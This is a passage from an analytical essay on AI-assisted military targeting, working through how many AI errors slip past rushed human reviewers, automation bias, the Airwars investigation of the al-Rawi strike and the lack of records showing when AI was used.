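The number of errors that get past review each day is the number of daily recommendations multiplied by the share that are wrong and by the share of errors that reviewers miss. The table assumes that 10% of recommendations are wrong.

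| Share of errors caught | Errors that pass at 1,000 a day | Errors that pass at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 250 |
| 20% | 80 | 400 |

With 80% of errors caught, 20 pass each day at the old volume and 100 at the new one. To hold the number at 20, reviewers would have to catch 96%, and unless the army hires more of them, they have a fifth of the time in which to do it. If the rush lowers their catch rate to 50%, the number rises to 250. (Not every recommendation leads to a strike, so these are not counts of wrong strikes.)

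A more accurate model makes fewer errors but may also make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a new model halved the error rate from 10% to 5%, but reviewers caught only 60% of errors instead of 80%, uncaught errors would still affect 2% of recommendations.

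How long reviewers take is disputed. Vision of Humanity reports that one Israeli officer spent 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, just enough to check that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the fault lay in a policy that tolerated too many errors. An army can set a bad threshold for either kind of system, and the reviewer can do little about it.

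### Strikes without a record

Commanders could estimate their own error and catch rates if they knew which strikes had relied on AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, suggests they often don't know. In February 2024 a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped to find targets for a wave of more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally.

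When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the chief technology officer had described. If that is true, it is hard to see how the investigation could have supported the first statement.

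The technology in question was task-specific vision software, since Maven had no LLM until late 2024. Poor records are therefore a fault in how the military runs its systems, whether it uses LLMs or task-specific software.

Without a record, investigators can't tell a false recommendation from a correct one that someone misused, or from an error that people made alone. They also can't compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI, so a faulty detector stays in service and nobody learns which threshold to change. Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's civilian harm reviews and has so far found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

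Khlaaf told PBS that recording whether a recommendation came from AI is "quite a trivial engineering feature". A useful record would also need to include what the system recommended, what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, what the reviewer decided and what later turned out to be true. Penda's software kept this kind of log, so Penda could report that red alerts had become less common.

### Unfit for autonomy, unfit for support?

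Khlaaf's claim that a model unfit for autonomous weapons is also unfit for decision support is wrong as a general rule. In the Penda study, clinicians made fewer errors with GPT-4o than without it, though few people would let it treat patients alone. The clinicians made the decisions themselves, had the patient in front of them, and got an alert only when the LLM found a problem.

Her argument is much stronger for rapid targeting, where reviewers may need to catch nine errors out of ten. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, expert radiologists working without combat time pressure avoided repeating about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in the best format. Very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study overcame fewer than half of the wrong prompts. A targeter who has 72 seconds and cannot see why the system flagged a building is unlikely to do better. Anthropic's distinction between decision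 support and autonomy makes little practical difference in rapid targeting.

Reviewers need more than time, since repeated reviews of the site in Minab left an outdated entry in the target database. They also need a source that the system didn't use, such as a current photograph or a public map. An army could test its review process by planting known errors in an exercise, as the medical trials did, and counting how many its staff catch at wartime speed, but public reporting on Maven includes no such count.
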